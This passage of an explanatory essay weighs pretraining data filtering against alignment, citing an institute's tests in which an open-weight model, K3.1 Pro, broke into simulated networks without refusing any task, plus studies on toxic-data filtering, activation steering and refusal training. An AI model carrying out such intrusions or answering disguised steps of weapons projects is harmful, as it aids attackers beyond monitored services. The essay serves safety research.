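A successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in computing fees. With so few attempts, the test could miss a moderate difference between the models. The networks also had no defenders to respond to an intrusion, and setting off alarms did not count against the models.

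Moonshot's model, which anyone could download, attacked the test networks about as well as one of the strongest closed models of six months before, even though the company had deliberately removed security data. The test can't show how much difference the removal made, because the institute didn't have the unfiltered version to compare. It also measured attacks on networks, not the exploit development that Moonshot had tested.

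The results are compatible with Moonshot's claim about the absolute frontier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models solved the hardest network in every run they completed, so more capable attackers already existed. But those models run on a company's servers, where the company can monitor them and block users. K3.1 Pro was an advance for anyone who wants a model without such controls. The institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive cyber ability, and K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5. If the removal slowed open models' progress, the effect was too small to see in that gap.

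K3.1 Pro is one model from one company, and outsiders haven't examined its filter, so it doesn't prove that skills are impossible to remove. It is still better evidence about capable models than the small language models in most filtering studies, because it can perform the dangerous tasks. It weakens the case for data removal as the main protection against cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence about biology, where more of the danger lies in facts that a model can't learn through practice.

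### Does ignorance make a model harder to align?

Even a filter that works might make a model harder to align, as advocates of steering warn, because the model would have seen too little harmful material. The best evidence for this concerns toxic language.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), varying the age, quality and toxicity of the training text. Filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce it, but also worse at identifying it. A company that wants a model to moderate an online forum might therefore prefer one trained on some toxic text.

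In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues trained models with about a billion weights on mixtures of ordinary web text and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. Models trained on more 4chan posts initially produced more toxic text, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which made it easier to suppress by steering their activations. After steering, models trained with some toxic data had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on clean text.

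A simple calculation shows why distinct representations help. Suppose $t$ is the direction for toxicity, $f$ is the direction for informal language, and both have length 1. Steering subtracts $\alpha t$ from the activations, which changes their component along $f$ by

$$\Delta_f = -\alpha\,(t \cdot f)$$

A model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity and informal language with overlapping directions, for example with $t \cdot f = 0.6$. Subtracting $5t$ then also reduces the informal-language component by 3 units. If the model has learned to distinguish the two concepts and $t \cdot f$ is only 0.1, the same steering reduces that component by 0.5, so the developer can suppress toxicity just as strongly with less damage to ordinary casual writing.

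However, Rathi and Radford found that models trained with token filtering to remove medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions, which a developer would want as a second safeguard. So a developer can remove much of a subject from a model and still align the model's behaviour on that subject.

### How both findings can hold

Refusing a medical question requires much less knowledge than answering it. A person with no medical training can tell that a question about drug doses is medical and pass it to a doctor. A filtered model may likewise recognize medical questions from the words around the technical terms. Token filtering makes this easier because it keeps the rest of each document. With loss masking, the model also reads the medical terms. Refusal training then uses examples of medical questions to teach the model where the boundary lies.

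Toxicity doesn't have such a clear boundary. The same word may be an insult, a joke between friends or a quotation in a news report. A model needs many examples to learn the difference, and filtering can remove them. The studies also measured different things, so their results don't contradict one another. Longpre and colleagues tested recognition of toxic text, Kenneth Li's group tested how cleanly steering could suppress it, and Rathi and Radford tested refusals on a whole subject.

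The distinction matters because some dangerous knowledge resembles medicine and some resembles toxicity. A model can probably learn to recognise most questions about enhancing viruses without knowing how to do it. It may need much more knowledge to recognise a harmless-looking request that forms one step of a weapons project. If so, a filtered model might fail to refuse such a request, as critics of filtering fear. All these experiments used fairly small models, and none tested disguised requests of this kind.

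When a model fails to refuse a request, missing knowledge can limit the harm only if the harm depends on that knowledge. If a model lacks medical knowledge and answers a medical question anyway, the answer will probably be useless to someone who needs expert help, although it could still mislead a patient. A model doesn't need special knowledge to be abusive, so filtering toxic text gives no comparable protection when training fails.

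K3.1 Pro still had enough skill to break into simulated networks in the British tests, and Faisal reports that it refused none of the tasks, so the testers needed no jailbreak. It's unclear from the tests whether removing the security data contributed to the lack of refusals, or whether Moonshot had simply not trained the model to refuse such requests. Refusals would have done little to stop someone with the weights, but they could have stopped some people who only use the model through Moonshot's own service.
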